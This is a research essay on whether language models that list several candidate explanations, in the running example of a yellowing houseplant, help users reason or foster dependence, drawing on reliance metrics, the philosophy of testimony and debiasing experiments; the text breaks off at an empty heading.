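# Whether a language model that offers several candidate explanations supports the user's reasoning or encourages dependence

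## What counts as offering a range of explanations, and what counts as dependence?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them questions they once took to a reference book or a knowledgeable friend. Many of these questions ask for an explanation, such as why a car stalls or what a symptom means. The assistant can reply with one explanation or several. Psychology, philosophy and the study of human–computer interaction can all help answer whether several explanations help people think for themselves or just give them more text to depend on, but the question needs some definitions before evidence can help answer it.

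When a user asks why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow, a model might give a single answer, such as overwatering, or a range answer, such as overwatering, a nitrogen shortage or a root disease. Each cause in a range answer is a candidate explanation, meaning an account that could explain the facts. A reply that names only overwatering is a single answer even if it includes a paragraph on how waterlogged soil starves roots of oxygen. "Probably overwatering, but it could be something else" is also a single answer, because it names no other cause for the user to check.

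### The forms of a range answer

The simplest way to offer a range of explanations is an unranked list. It gives the user other causes to consider if the soil is dry and overwatering doesn't fit. But she has to judge how likely each cause is, and she may not be able to if she knows nothing about plants. With a ranked list, she knows which cause to check first, but not how much more likely overwatering is than the others.

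A list with probabilities shows how likely each explanation is, which a ranking does not. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a small open model to write such lists. In their worked example, a patient has a fever and coughs blood, and the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reader can see that the top candidate is more likely wrong than right. There is some reason to doubt the numbers, though, because the model's reasoning text ranks bronchitis below pneumonia but its list gives both 0.30. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of diagnosis by language models, also cautions that the probabilities it elicits are not the model's internal belief.

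When only one explanation on a list can be right, the probabilities should add up to no more than one. They can add up to less if the list omits some causes. For example, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 leave 0.1 for causes not listed. When more than one explanation can be right, the total can exceed one. Overwatering often leads to root disease, so a plant may well have both problems, and probabilities of 0.6 for one and 0.5 for the other would be reasonable.

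A fuller form gives the evidence for and against each candidate. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024; XAI is short for explainable AI) presents a display of this sort for judging whether a house would sell at a low, medium or high price. Its evidence came from a statistical classifier, not a language model. A clue counts for a candidate if it is more likely when that candidate is true than when it is false. If soggy soil turns up in 80% of overwatered plants and in 20% of plants that yellow for other reasons, it is four times as likely with overwatering, so it counts for that explanation. The user can check these reasons against her own plant. She can also discount the soggy soil if she watered the plant an hour ago, since the soil would be soggy anyway.

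Le and colleagues compared three displays: a recommendation with its evidence, the same evidence with the recommendation hidden, and evidence for all three price bands with no recommendation. Their design distinguishes how many candidates a system presents from whether it endorses one. For example, a ranked list with overwatering at the top still contains a recommendation.

Finally, the user can ask the same question several times and collect separately generated answers. If they differ, she learns that the model's answer is unsettled, but often they repeat each other. On a set of medical cases, Puri and colleagues drew three separate answers from a model trained to give one, and scored their variety at 0.62, where 1 means that all three differ. A model trained to list three answers together scored 1.00, but its first answer was right in only 42% of cases, compared with 50% for the separate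 answers.

### Reliance as a fraction

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output. It is behaviour that an observer can count, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two partly because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Self-reports of reliance are a poor substitute for observation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the recommendation, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

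Suppose a person diagnoses ten yellowing plants. For each plant, she makes a first guess, sees a single recommendation from a model, and then gives a final answer.

| Plant | True cause | First guess | Recommendation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overwatering | Overwatering | Overwatering | Overwatering |
| 2 | Overwatering | Nitrogen | Overwatering | Overwatering |
| 3 | Nitrogen | Overwatering | Nitrogen | Nitrogen |
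| 4 | Root disease | Root disease | Root disease | Root disease |
| 5 | Nitrogen | Overwatering | Nitrogen | Overwatering |
| 6 | Overwatering | Overwatering | Overwatering | Overwatering |
| 7 | Nitrogen | Nitrogen | Overwatering | Overwatering |
| 8 | Root disease | Overwatering | Overwatering | Overwatering |
| 9 | Nitrogen | Nitrogen | Overwatering | Nitrogen |
| 10 | Root disease | Nitrogen | Overwatering | Nitrogen |

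The model is right about plants 1 to 6 and wrong about the rest. Le and colleagues define the two errors of reliance like this:

*Over-reliance* = cases where the person gives the system's wrong answer ÷ all cases where the system is wrong

*Under-reliance* = cases where the person departs from the system's right answer ÷ all cases where the system is right

She followed wrong advice on plants 7 and 8, so her over-reliance is 2/4, or 50%. She rejected right advice only on plant 5, so her under-reliance is 1/6, or 17%. On plant 10 she rejected wrong advice but still gave a wrong answer.

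For plant 8, she had settled on overwatering before she saw the recommendation, so nobody can tell from the table whether she relied on the model or merely agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis give a stricter formula. It counts only the cases where the person gave up a right first guess for wrong advice, and divides that count by all the cases where the first guess and the advice differed. Her guess and the advice differed on six plants, and only plant 7 qualifies, so over-reliance across the same ten decisions is 17% instead of 50%. Comparing percentages from two experiments therefore tells us little unless we know what each was divided by.

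Whether the total is excessive also depends on the test, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several. Under one, people rely too much if they accept advice more often than the system is right. She does, because her final answer matches the model's on seven plants and the model is right about six. Under another, people rely too much if they accept wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice. She passes this test easily, accepting 50% of the wrong advice and 83% of the right advice.

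*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. If a model is right about 90 plants in 100, and a user is right about 60 and can't tell which cases the model gets wrong, her best policy is to accept every answer. The fraction above would then put her over-reliance at 100%. Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. They split the loss from falling short of that ideal into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom, and one from following it on the wrong occasions. If a range answer helps, it probably reduces the second loss, because it gives the user grounds for telling one plant from another.

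All of these counts assume a single recommendation that the user can accept or reject. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask what reliance would mean when a language model argues for both of two options. When the model offers a range of explanations, an experimenter might treat only the top candidate as the advice, or might count any choice from the list as acceptance. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the real cause is spider mites, which the list omits, and the user picks root disease, which is listed third. She has over-relied if any choice from the list counts, but not if only the top candidate does. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting false statements in a chatbot's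 replies and checking how many remained in participants' finished work. That method suits a long conversation better than counting acceptances does, but it detects only the planted errors.

### Scoring stated probabilities

When a model or a user states probabilities, counting right answers discards most of the information. The usual alternative is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false).

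Suppose a forecaster gives overwatering a probability of 0.9 for each of two plants and is right about one of them. The gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.1 and 0.9. Their squares are 0.01 and 0.81, which average to a score of 0.41, where lower is better. A more cautious forecaster who says 0.6 both times gets squares of 0.16 and 0.36, for a score of 0.26. Both would have done better by saying 0.5, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the probability is 0.7 gets the best expected score by stating 0.7.

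Puri and colleagues score a list by averaging the squared gaps over its candidates. A list that puts overwatering at 0.6, nitrogen at 0.2 and root disease at 0.1 scores 0.07 if overwatering turns out to be the only cause and about 0.34 if nitrogen does. Le and colleagues used the Brier score on people, who had to divide 100 points among the three price bands. So the measure can apply both to the list and to the person who has read it.

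### Three outcomes that come apart

Studies of AI assistance measure at least three things, and people who say AI "helps" often conflate them. The first is how accurate users are while they have the system. The second is whether they rely on it appropriately, accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The third is how well they do later without it.

The rate at which people accept advice does not determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) considers an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Suppose the AI gives good advice on eight of twelve yes-or-no decisions, and the person follows its advice on eight. If she follows the eight good recommendations and overrules the four bad ones, she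 gets all twelve decisions right. If she follows the four bad ones and four of the good ones, she gets only four right.

A user can also have high accuracy without distinguishing good advice from bad, for example by accepting everything from a model that is right nine times in ten. Another user may be good at spotting bad advice but have no better answer, as happened with plant 10.

A user can rely on a model appropriately and still perform poorly without it. They might check every diagnosis by feeling the soil and inspecting the roots, and so accept exactly the right ones, yet have no idea which diagnoses to check once the model is gone. Conversely, an expert who ignores a good system does well alone but misses out on its help. Two recent studies suggest that doing well with AI does not mean doing well without it. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*,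 reports randomized trials in which people did better with AI and then worse without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a negative correlation (−0.307) between assisted and unassisted scores, but we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the help did harm or weaker players relied on it more.

### Two kinds of dependence

Over-reliance is a misjudgement on a particular occasion. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting habit of using the system instead of one's own judgement, and note that either can occur without the other. If a model never errs, its user cannot over-rely on it in the sense defined above, but she may still forget how to diagnose a plant.

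It also matters whether she depends on the model for the conclusion or for the possibilities. In the first case, the model names overwatering and she waters less. In the second, she weighs the three causes carefully and chooses among them herself, but would not have thought of nitrogen or root disease on her own. To tell these apart, we could test her after she stops using the model. We could first give her a new plant and three candidate causes to see whether she chooses well, then a plant with no candidates to see what causes she comes up with.

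An answer that offers several explanations could plausibly make the user less dependent on the model for a conclusion, because she still has to do some of the judging. But it could make her more dependent on the model for possibilities, because it supplies them before she has tried to think of any. She may also feel that she has considered every possibility after considering only those the model listed.

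Every explanation a language model lists can be valid while many others are missing. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles for which they could enumerate every hypothesis that fit the observations, such as all the stacks of blocks that look the same from above. The models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often kept producing valid hypotheses, but they found a smaller share of them as the number of valid ones grew. Arithmetic from the paper shows why. If twenty explanations fit the facts and three of them account for 98% of a model's probability, twenty separate answers will contain on average no more than 3 + 20 × 0.02 = 3.4 different explanations. The puzzles are artificial, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and asking for a single list discourages repetition. But a list without repeats can still be incomplete, and a user who depends on it for the possibilities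 is the least able to notice. Including "other causes" in the list, with a probability, would at least show that explanations may be missing.

Dependence means needing the system for reasoning one could otherwise do, so not every use of a list counts as dependence. A beginner who has never heard of nitrogen shortage loses no ability by reading about it, and she may remember it next time. An experienced gardener who used to run through the causes in her head, and now asks the model instead, could lose that ability. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring ability before the help as well as after it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes such before-and-after designs as a common approach, and attributes the difference to whether using AI preserves or displaces the mental work that learning needs. For a yellowing plant, that work includes thinking of possible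 causes.

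## How does telling someone what to believe differ from equipping them to judge?

A gardener asks a model why her plant is yellowing, reads that she has overwatered it, and believes this. If the model is right and she has good reason to trust it, she may well know the cause. But she might not be able to explain how too much water turns leaves yellow, or to recognise the same problem in a different plant. Philosophers call what we learn on someone else's word "testimony". Most accept that it can pass on knowledge, but they disagree about whether it can pass on understanding and how far a person should rely on it.

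### When it is rational to defer

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with the many things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburetor needs rebuilding. On Hardwig's account, a mechanic who has inspected the carburetor has evidence about it, while the owner only has evidence that the mechanic did the work needed to diagnose the problem. Hardwig argues that the owner's evidence is still a good reason to believe the diagnosis.

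Hardwig also argues that laypeople often can't do better by investigating for themselves. They may lack the training to carry out the inquiry, assess its results or even understand them. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, believes that relativity physics is correct but can't read the books that support it. He concludes that it is sometimes rational not to think for himself, because trying to do so about everything would make his beliefs cruder and less reliable. Scientists also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without holding the evidence, or only the group knows them.

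However, a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. A model can serve as a link in such a chain when it repeats what plant scientists have found about waterlogged roots. But if it guesses why one particular plant is yellow, and nobody has examined the plant, then no one in the chain has the evidence, even though the reply may read exactly like the first.

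Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that once a person takes someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief replaces her own reasons rather than adding to them. She is justified in this if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Epistemic Authority*, the book in which Zagzebski developed this view, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a reliable enough language model would presumably qualify.

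If the model is right about 90 plants in 100 and the gardener about 60, she can expect to get 90 right by always deferring to the model. If she relies on her own judgement for 20 plants picked at random, she can expect to get 0.9 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 84 right. Zagzebski doesn't regard deferring as a loss of autonomy, because a self-governing person reflects on how reliable she is, finds that others are sometimes more reliable, and believes them for that reason.

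*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing one's reasons in this way has problematic results. One possible result is a loss of understanding. If the gardener feels that the soil is soggy, then sets that observation aside because the model has told her the cause, her belief may be just as likely to be true, but she has given up the part of it she could have explained.

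Zagzebski's rule also applies when a model offers several explanations. If the model gives a probability for each possible cause, and the gardener adopts all the numbers on its authority without assessing any of them, the model has still told the gardener what to believe.

Carter, writing about technologies that enhance thinking, holds that an autonomous thinker can hand work to other people and to machines as long as she keeps directing her own inquiry. He argues that some enhancements undermine this self-direction, but that even some extreme ones could be part of what makes a thinker autonomous. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy argue that any autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. On this view, the gardener could accept every diagnosis and remain autonomous if she decides which questions to hand over and notices when the arrangement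 stops working.

*Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen, 2018) discusses Elijah Millgram's argument that practical reasoning now draws on so many specialised fields that nobody can check all of it. An answer that offers a gardener several explanations, citing soil chemistry for one and plant pathology for another, could leave her in this position. She can compare the two arguments but may not be able to tell whether either is sound.

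### What testimony tends to leave out

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Like *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (Hills, 2009), it is about moral understanding, but the abilities are easy to picture with a plant as the example.

| Ability | With the yellowing plant |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow an account of how wet soil starves roots of oxygen |
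| Explain it in one's own words | Tell a neighbour why the leaves are yellow |
| Infer the result from the reason | Expect yellow leaves on hearing that the soil has been soggy for weeks |
| Infer a similar result from a similar reason | Expect trouble for a fern in a pot with no drainage hole |
| Give the right reason for the result | Name waterlogging as the cause of the yellow leaves |
| Give the right reason for a similar result | Work out why the fern is wilting |

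A gardener who has only memorised "overwatering" can name the cause of one plant's trouble, but she may not be able to work out what is wrong with another, such as a fern. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to do something. Nobody learns to swim just by hearing it described, and Hills thinks people usually have to acquire understanding through practice too. When a model lists several possible causes, choosing among them gives the gardener practice at finding the right reason. But it prepares her less well for the fern, where she may have no list to choose from.

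Some philosophers reply that understanding why something is so is just knowing why. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow because it leaves out first-person experience. Hills thinks the important question is whether testimony can pass on understanding as well as it passes on ordinary knowledge. The fern example suggests that it can't, whatever we call the difference.

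### An argument for naming the rivals

One argument for range answers starts from what understanding requires. Let A be the true explanation and B a rival:

1. To understand why A is true, a person must see why A is true rather than B.
2. A single answer omits B.
3. A range answer supplies B.
4. So a range answer serves understanding better than a single answer.

Understanding an explanation probably doesn't always require knowing a rival explanation. Someone can understand how waterlogged soil turns leaves yellow without having heard of nitrogen shortage. But she can't defend the diagnosis, because nitrogen shortage also turns leaves yellow. A rival is therefore more plausibly needed for judging which explanation applies than for understanding how one works.

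"Rather than" can also refer to the thing we want to explain. The gardener might ask why this plant is yellow when the one beside it is green. If both get the same fertilizer, weak fertilizer alone doesn't explain the difference. A list of causes won't account for that comparison unless she mentions the second plant or the model asks about it.

A single answer often omits B, but it doesn't have to. A model could reply, "It's overwatering. A nitrogen shortage would have yellowed the oldest leaves first, and yours are yellowing all over." This single answer also explains why the rival fails, and it may teach the gardener more than a list would. But the model has ruled out the rival for her, and she has only had to follow the reasoning, which is the first ability in Hills's list.

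An answer that offers several explanations may only name them. If a gardener doesn't know what a nitrogen shortage looks like, adding it to the list of possible causes gives her another possibility but no way to judge it. She also needs to learn that a shortage usually yellows the oldest leaves first, so that she can check her plants. And if the list omits the real cause, she can reason well about every candidate and still get the wrong answer.

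She also takes the list itself on trust. The claim that these are the causes worth considering is testimony, and she may have no more evidence for it than for a single diagnosis. Hardwig similarly says that checking one doctor by asking others extends and refines a patient's reliance without ending it. So a user who chooses from a list is less independent than she may feel. But this is no reason to prefer a single answer, since that also depends on which causes the model considered, and usually doesn't mention them.

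Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because naming B may be necessary but not sufficient for seeing why A is true rather than B. Offering several explanations may also leave people with less accurate beliefs. Suppose a model's single answers are right 90% of the time, but people who see an unranked list choose correctly only 70% of the time. Then 20 more people in every 100 end up with a false belief, and by Hills's definition nobody can understand why something is true if it is false.

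Hills argues that it can be rational to forgo knowledge in order to exercise one's own understanding. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives only knowledge, but doubts that people would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. If that is right, a model has little reason to hide which candidate it favours. The user can read the recommendation and still work through the reasons, but experiments are needed to find out whether people do.

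A weaker argument still holds despite these objections. A response helps a user judge if it presents competing explanations, gives her reasons to favor some over others, and leaves some of the judging to her. A single answer that explains why an alternative fails does the first two. A bare list of explanations leaves all of the judging to her but gives her no reasons to choose between them.

### Questions in place of answers

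If understanding takes practice, a model might do more for a user by asking questions than by answering them. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes AI agents that help people inquire. He thinks people will need such agents because modern life presents more choices than anyone can think through. But an agent that decides which options people notice could steer their lives. He compares this to nudging, which influences people's choices without removing any options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out.

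Koralus's alternative is an agent that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that the student knows the main views on a subject and the questions that bear on them, then helps the student reach a considered view, which may differ from the tutor's own. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks whether someone knows the time if they look at a watch that shows noon, when it is noon, without realising that the watch is broken. Most people say no, so the student is likely to revise their view. Koralus argues that the new view belongs to the student, whoever raised the question, because the student reached it through their own judgment.

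He calls the goal erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if considering any question from an appropriate range would not change it. An agent of this kind might ask the gardener whether the soil is wet below the surface and which leaves yellowed first. If she concludes that overwatering is the cause, and no further reasonable question would change her mind, her judgement is in equilibrium.

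Questions can steer people too, as Koralus acknowledges. A question can be manipulative, and even an honest tutor's views influence which questions the tutor asks. As a safeguard, Koralus requires the agent to seek the truth and to aim to help the user reach equilibrium. But the user can't easily check this by reading the questions. If the agent asks only about water, the gardener will probably conclude that water is the problem. An open recommendation would at least have shown her which explanation the system favored.

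Koralus also accepts that too many questions lead to scepticism and paralysis. He replies that people need only respond to relevant questions when they arise, and that communities of inquirers develop a shared sense of which questions matter. Somebody still has to decide which questions to build into the agent, and he concedes that nobody can fully settle the appropriate range.

More seriously, a stable judgement can be wrong. Koralus allows that tutor and student may both reach equilibrium while disagreeing. That may be tolerable in philosophy, but if a gardener and a botanist settle on incompatible diagnoses, at least one of them is mistaken. Hardwig says that a layperson can raise an objection but needs an expert to judge whether it is any good, so the gardener's judgement may be stable only because she knows too little to recognise a good objection to it.

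People can own their judgements and still depend on the agent. The gardener might reach every diagnosis through her own reasoning and still not know what to ask once the agent is gone. Koralus outlines a design but offers no experiment that tests for this kind of dependence. As an early sign that his goal is feasible, he cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But we can't infer from a change in belief how well people can judge the next claim alone.

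### Four questions a user might ask

A single answer is appropriate for a settled scientific question, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and listing "no" as a live possibility would mislead. The model can still equip the user to judge by explaining why a rival explanation failed. Some sceptics once suggested that an inherited trait made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If that trait fully explained the link, giving up smoking wouldn't lower a person's risk, but it does. Learning this helps the user understand the evidence better without having to decide the question themselves.

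Historians still disagree about why the First World War broke out. Hardwig grants that when experts are divided, a layperson has no method for deciding what to believe. She can suspend belief or, if she must have an opinion, accept that it has no rational basis. An answer that gives several explanations would be accurate testimony about what historians think, whereas a single explanation would hide their disagreement. She may not be able to tell which historian is right, but she could learn what they disagree about and see that some explanations answer different questions. The alliances between the great powers help explain why a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia spread across Europe. They don't explain as well why this happened in 1914 rather than 1912, when the alliances were much the same.

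Hardwig is stricter about undiagnosed symptoms, such as an irregular heartbeat. He says the patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on the problem. This seems to count against a model offering several possible explanations, but it doesn't support offering a single one either. Without an examination, nobody has the evidence that would make it rational for the patient to defer.

A list of possible explanations can prepare a patient for judgements he has to make himself, such as how soon to see a doctor and what to mention. Hardwig lets laypeople suggest alternatives as long as an expert judges them. Without the list, the patient might not have thought to ask "Could it be my thyroid?", which the doctor can order a test for. But if two doctors then disagree, he can't use the list to decide which to believe. Hardwig calls the problem of identifying the best expert "excruciating"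 and leaves it open.

Hills's example of a personal moral choice is whether to eat meat. She sees nothing wrong with trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems important to make up one's own mind about whether eating them is wrong. Hills argues that a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. A model that sets out the reasons for several positions, instead of delivering only a verdict, leaves the user to weigh them and decide. The user can also ask which position the model favours and assess its reply as advice, which Hills allows.

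Hills doesn't rule out moral deference altogether. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and who would do better to believe the women who point it out. Sliwa goes further and defends moral testimony in general. She argues that in some of the cases where relying on testimony looks odd, we are troubled that the person doesn't already know a basic moral truth, and there is nothing wrong with learning it from someone else.

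The disagreement matters most to a user who has thought hard about eating meat and still can't decide. Sliwa's view would let her take the word of someone whose judgement she has reason to trust. It is less clear that she has reason to trust a language model's moral judgement. A good record of diagnosing plants wouldn't give her one, and nobody can check the model's moral answers the way they can check a diagnosis, by seeing what later happens to the plant.

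## Does considering alternative explanations improve people's reasoning?

The advice to consider rival explanations is older than the experiments that test whether doing so improves judgment. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, an 1890 lecture reprinted in *Science* in 1965, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin recommended working with several explanations at once. He thought that a scientist who has found one satisfactory explanation soon feels "affection for his intellectual child" and stops judging it fairly. Calling the theory provisional doesn't help, in his view, if the scientist still investigates only that theory. By the same reasoning, a model that gives a gardener one diagnosis and adds "but it could be something else" wouldn't do much to prevent this bias.

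Chamberlin accepted that several explanations could be true at once. He thought that rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust had probably all helped to form the Great Lakes. He also intended the method for teaching and citizenship, and he contrasted memorising what earlier thinkers had found with trying to think independently. But he had no experimental evidence that the method works, and psychologists didn't start testing it in earnest until the second half of the twentieth century.

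### Listing reasons against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. They answered ten questions this way, and for ten more they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. The results cover the 68 volunteers who used the probability scale properly.

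| | Ordinary way | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

When the volunteers answered questions in the ordinary way, without listing reasons, they barely beat the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Listing reasons removed about two-thirds of their overconfidence. The rise in right answers was small enough to be chance. Everyone did the ordinary questions first, so practice might explain some of the improvement, though a second experiment found no sign that people improved with practice.

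In that second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer changed almost nothing, presumably because people already think of such reasons unprompted. Writing a reason against it improved calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that turn out right. But the gain was smaller than in the first experiment, with overconfidence falling only from 7.4 points to 5.2. People also found it hard to write reasons against their answers. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 volunteers in this group for writing mostly reasons in favour, though the result held with them included.

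People who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it didn't improve significantly, which surprised the researchers. The reason against often just qualified the reason for. The order didn't seem to matter, since another 44 volunteers who wrote their reasons before choosing an answer did no better.

The lists from the first experiment suggest why a balanced pair might do so little. People were more confident when they gave stronger reasons for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56). Their confidence was essentially unrelated to the strength of their reasons against it (0.00) or for the other answer (0.03). If readers treat a model's answer in the same way, a gardener who settles on overwatering as the explanation could read the reasons for and against it and base her confidence only on the reasons for it.

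### Better judgement or just less confidence?

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to reduce bias, describes two possible reasons why considering alternatives works. People may choose an answer midway between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and answer closer to the middle of the scale. Either would correct overconfidence without improving how people weigh evidence.

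Whether considering alternatives improves a person's confidence judgments depends on how overconfident she was to begin with. Suppose a gardener is 90% sure of her diagnoses but right only 70% of the time. If thinking about alternatives lowers her confidence to 75%, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, improves from 0.25 to about 0.21. For a gardener who is 90% sure and right 90% of the time, the same drop worsens the score from 0.09 to about 0.11, because her confidence already matched her accuracy.

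Koriat and colleagues' data don't show which explanation is right. The researchers also measured resolution, which is higher when people state higher probabilities for their correct answers than for their wrong ones. A uniform drop in confidence wouldn't raise resolution. Resolution doubled, from 0.009 to 0.018, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

### The opposite, or any alternative

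People may be biased in how they read evidence as well as in how sure they are. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied how people assess new evidence on a social issue and, in a second experiment, how they test a first impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study's methods as highly if its results had gone the other way. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. This is plausible, since most people already think they are being fair, and the instruction to consider the opposite tells them what to do differently.

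Lord and colleagues also gave people materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and this too worked better than asking them to be fair. So even in the classic demonstration, people didn't always have to think of the alternative themselves.

Most causal explanations have no single opposite. If a plant is struggling, the alternatives to overwatering include both underwatering and a nitrogen shortage. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, argued that considering any plausible alternative is enough to reduce bias. In three experiments, people explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a single outcome tends to make it seem more likely than it is. Explaining a second one counteracted this, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first.

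Hirt and Markman's explanation is that working through one alternative leads people to imagine others. If reading a list has the same effect, a gardener who sees overwatering and nitrogen shortage listed as possible causes might go on to think of spider mites, which neither she nor the model had mentioned. That would count against the worry that a list makes people feel they have covered everything. But Hirt and Markman's participants had to construct the second explanation themselves, and the effect may depend on doing so.

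Recent tests suggest that the benefit is real but often modest. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) tested whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring, the pull of an initial figure on later judgements. Among people who had seen a high figure, the technique lowered two of four ratings of a supplier by about a third of a standard deviation and left the other two unchanged. It also lowered their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. These differences are statistically significant in a one-sided test but would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-sided test.

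### Looking for two rules

In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, the experimenter has a rule in mind for sets of three numbers and says that 2-4-6 fits it. The participant proposes other sets, hears whether each one fits, and announces the rule when she feels sure. Most people guess that the numbers must go up by two. They try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear that both fit, and announce the wrong rule. The real rule is only that the numbers must increase. A person who only tries sets that go up by two can't discover this, because all of those sets fit both rules.

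Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980), in *Strategies of Rule Discovery in an Inference Task*, first told people to look for sets that would prove them wrong. This changed which sets people tried, but not how often they solved the puzzle. People did better when they had to find two rules instead of one. The experimenters told them that every set was either a "DAX" or a "MED", and that 2-4-6 was a DAX. The DAX rule was the original rule, and MED covered every other set. About 60% of participants got the DAX rule right at their first announcement, compared with about 20% in Wason's original version.

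The reason is probably that a test meant to confirm one rule can refute the other. Suppose a participant thinks that DAX means going up by two and MED means going up by any other amount. She tries 1-2-3 to confirm her idea about MED. The experimenter replies that it is a DAX, which refutes her idea about DAX. She found the error without trying to prove herself wrong, because she had a second idea she wanted to confirm.

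The experimenters told participants that a second rule existed, but left them to work out what it was. An assistant could do the same for the gardener by asking what she would expect to see if the cause had nothing to do with water. Like an answer that lists several explanations, this would prompt her to consider alternatives, but she would have to come up with them herself. The approach suits Wason's puzzle unusually well because every possible set fits exactly one of the two rules and every test gets a clear and truthful reply. With a wilting fern, the possible causes may overlap and tests may give unclear results.

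### When more alternatives make people surer

Asking people to list more alternatives can increase their bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know how something turned out, that it was always likely to turn out that way. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, learned the outcome, and listed either two or ten ways the war could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias than those who had to list two.

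People can easily think of two alternatives but struggle to think of ten. The researchers suggest that people take this difficulty as evidence that the war was bound to end as it did. In a second experiment, people listed alternatives while furrowing their brows, which makes a task feel more effortful, and this also increased the bias. Experiments on beliefs that persist after their evidence has been discredited have found a similar reversal.

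A language model can produce ten alternatives in seconds, so a user who reads them doesn't have to struggle to think of them. This form of backfire is therefore less of a risk when a model lists alternatives than when it asks the user to think of more. To get the gardener to question her diagnosis, an assistant should probably ask her for one other cause rather than eight.

Long lists have a different problem, which can affect people who only read them. In six experiments on trivia questions and chance events, adding implausible alternatives, which psychologists call "duds", often increased how likely people thought the leading possibility was, apparently because it looked stronger by comparison. The effect was reliable in people's bets and verbal ratings of likelihood, but not in their numerical estimates, and it grew under time pressure. So if a model adds far-fetched causes to its list,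 the gardener may end up more certain that overwatering is to blame than if the model had named only one serious rival.

### A matrix of hypotheses

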